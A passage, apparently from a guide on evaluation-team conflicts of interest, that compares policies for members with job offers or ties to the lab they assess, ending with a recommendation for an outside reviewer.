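| Ruth | Keeps the offer, discloses it and writes no conclusions | May not join the team within a year of holding an offer |
| Tom | Keeps the award, discloses it and writes no conclusions | May not join the team or advise it |
| Nadia | Keeps running tests but writes no conclusions while interviewing | Leaves for the rest of the year; the reviewer rechecks all her work |
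| Paul | Joins the lab with no review of his work | Takes a year's paid leave first; the reviewer finishes before he joins |

The lighter policy keeps everyone's knowledge available and costs very little. But by month four, Ruth, Tom and Nadia can't write conclusions, so the other three have to write them all. One of those three is Paul, who will apply to the lab in month seven. The first report's 91% would remain unchanged, and nobody would look for the dropped test. Readers would see three honest disclosures but couldn't tell how far to adjust the findings.

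The stricter policy could fail because people hide more. Nadia would lose eight months of interesting work for agreeing to one interview, so she might tell nobody and ask the manager to get back to her in December. Without Ruth and Tom, the team might take much longer to find a flaw that takes knowledge of the lab's systems to spot. And in California, Paul could resign on the first day of his paid leave and start at the lab the next morning.

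The policy in the worked example can also fail, because it depends on Nadia reporting the manager's approach and on the lab letting the reviewer in. The 30-day recheck would also miss anything she softened earlier. An organisation that can afford only one addition to the lighter policy should probably choose the outside reviewer, because a reviewer can correct a finding without knowing who wanted a job.
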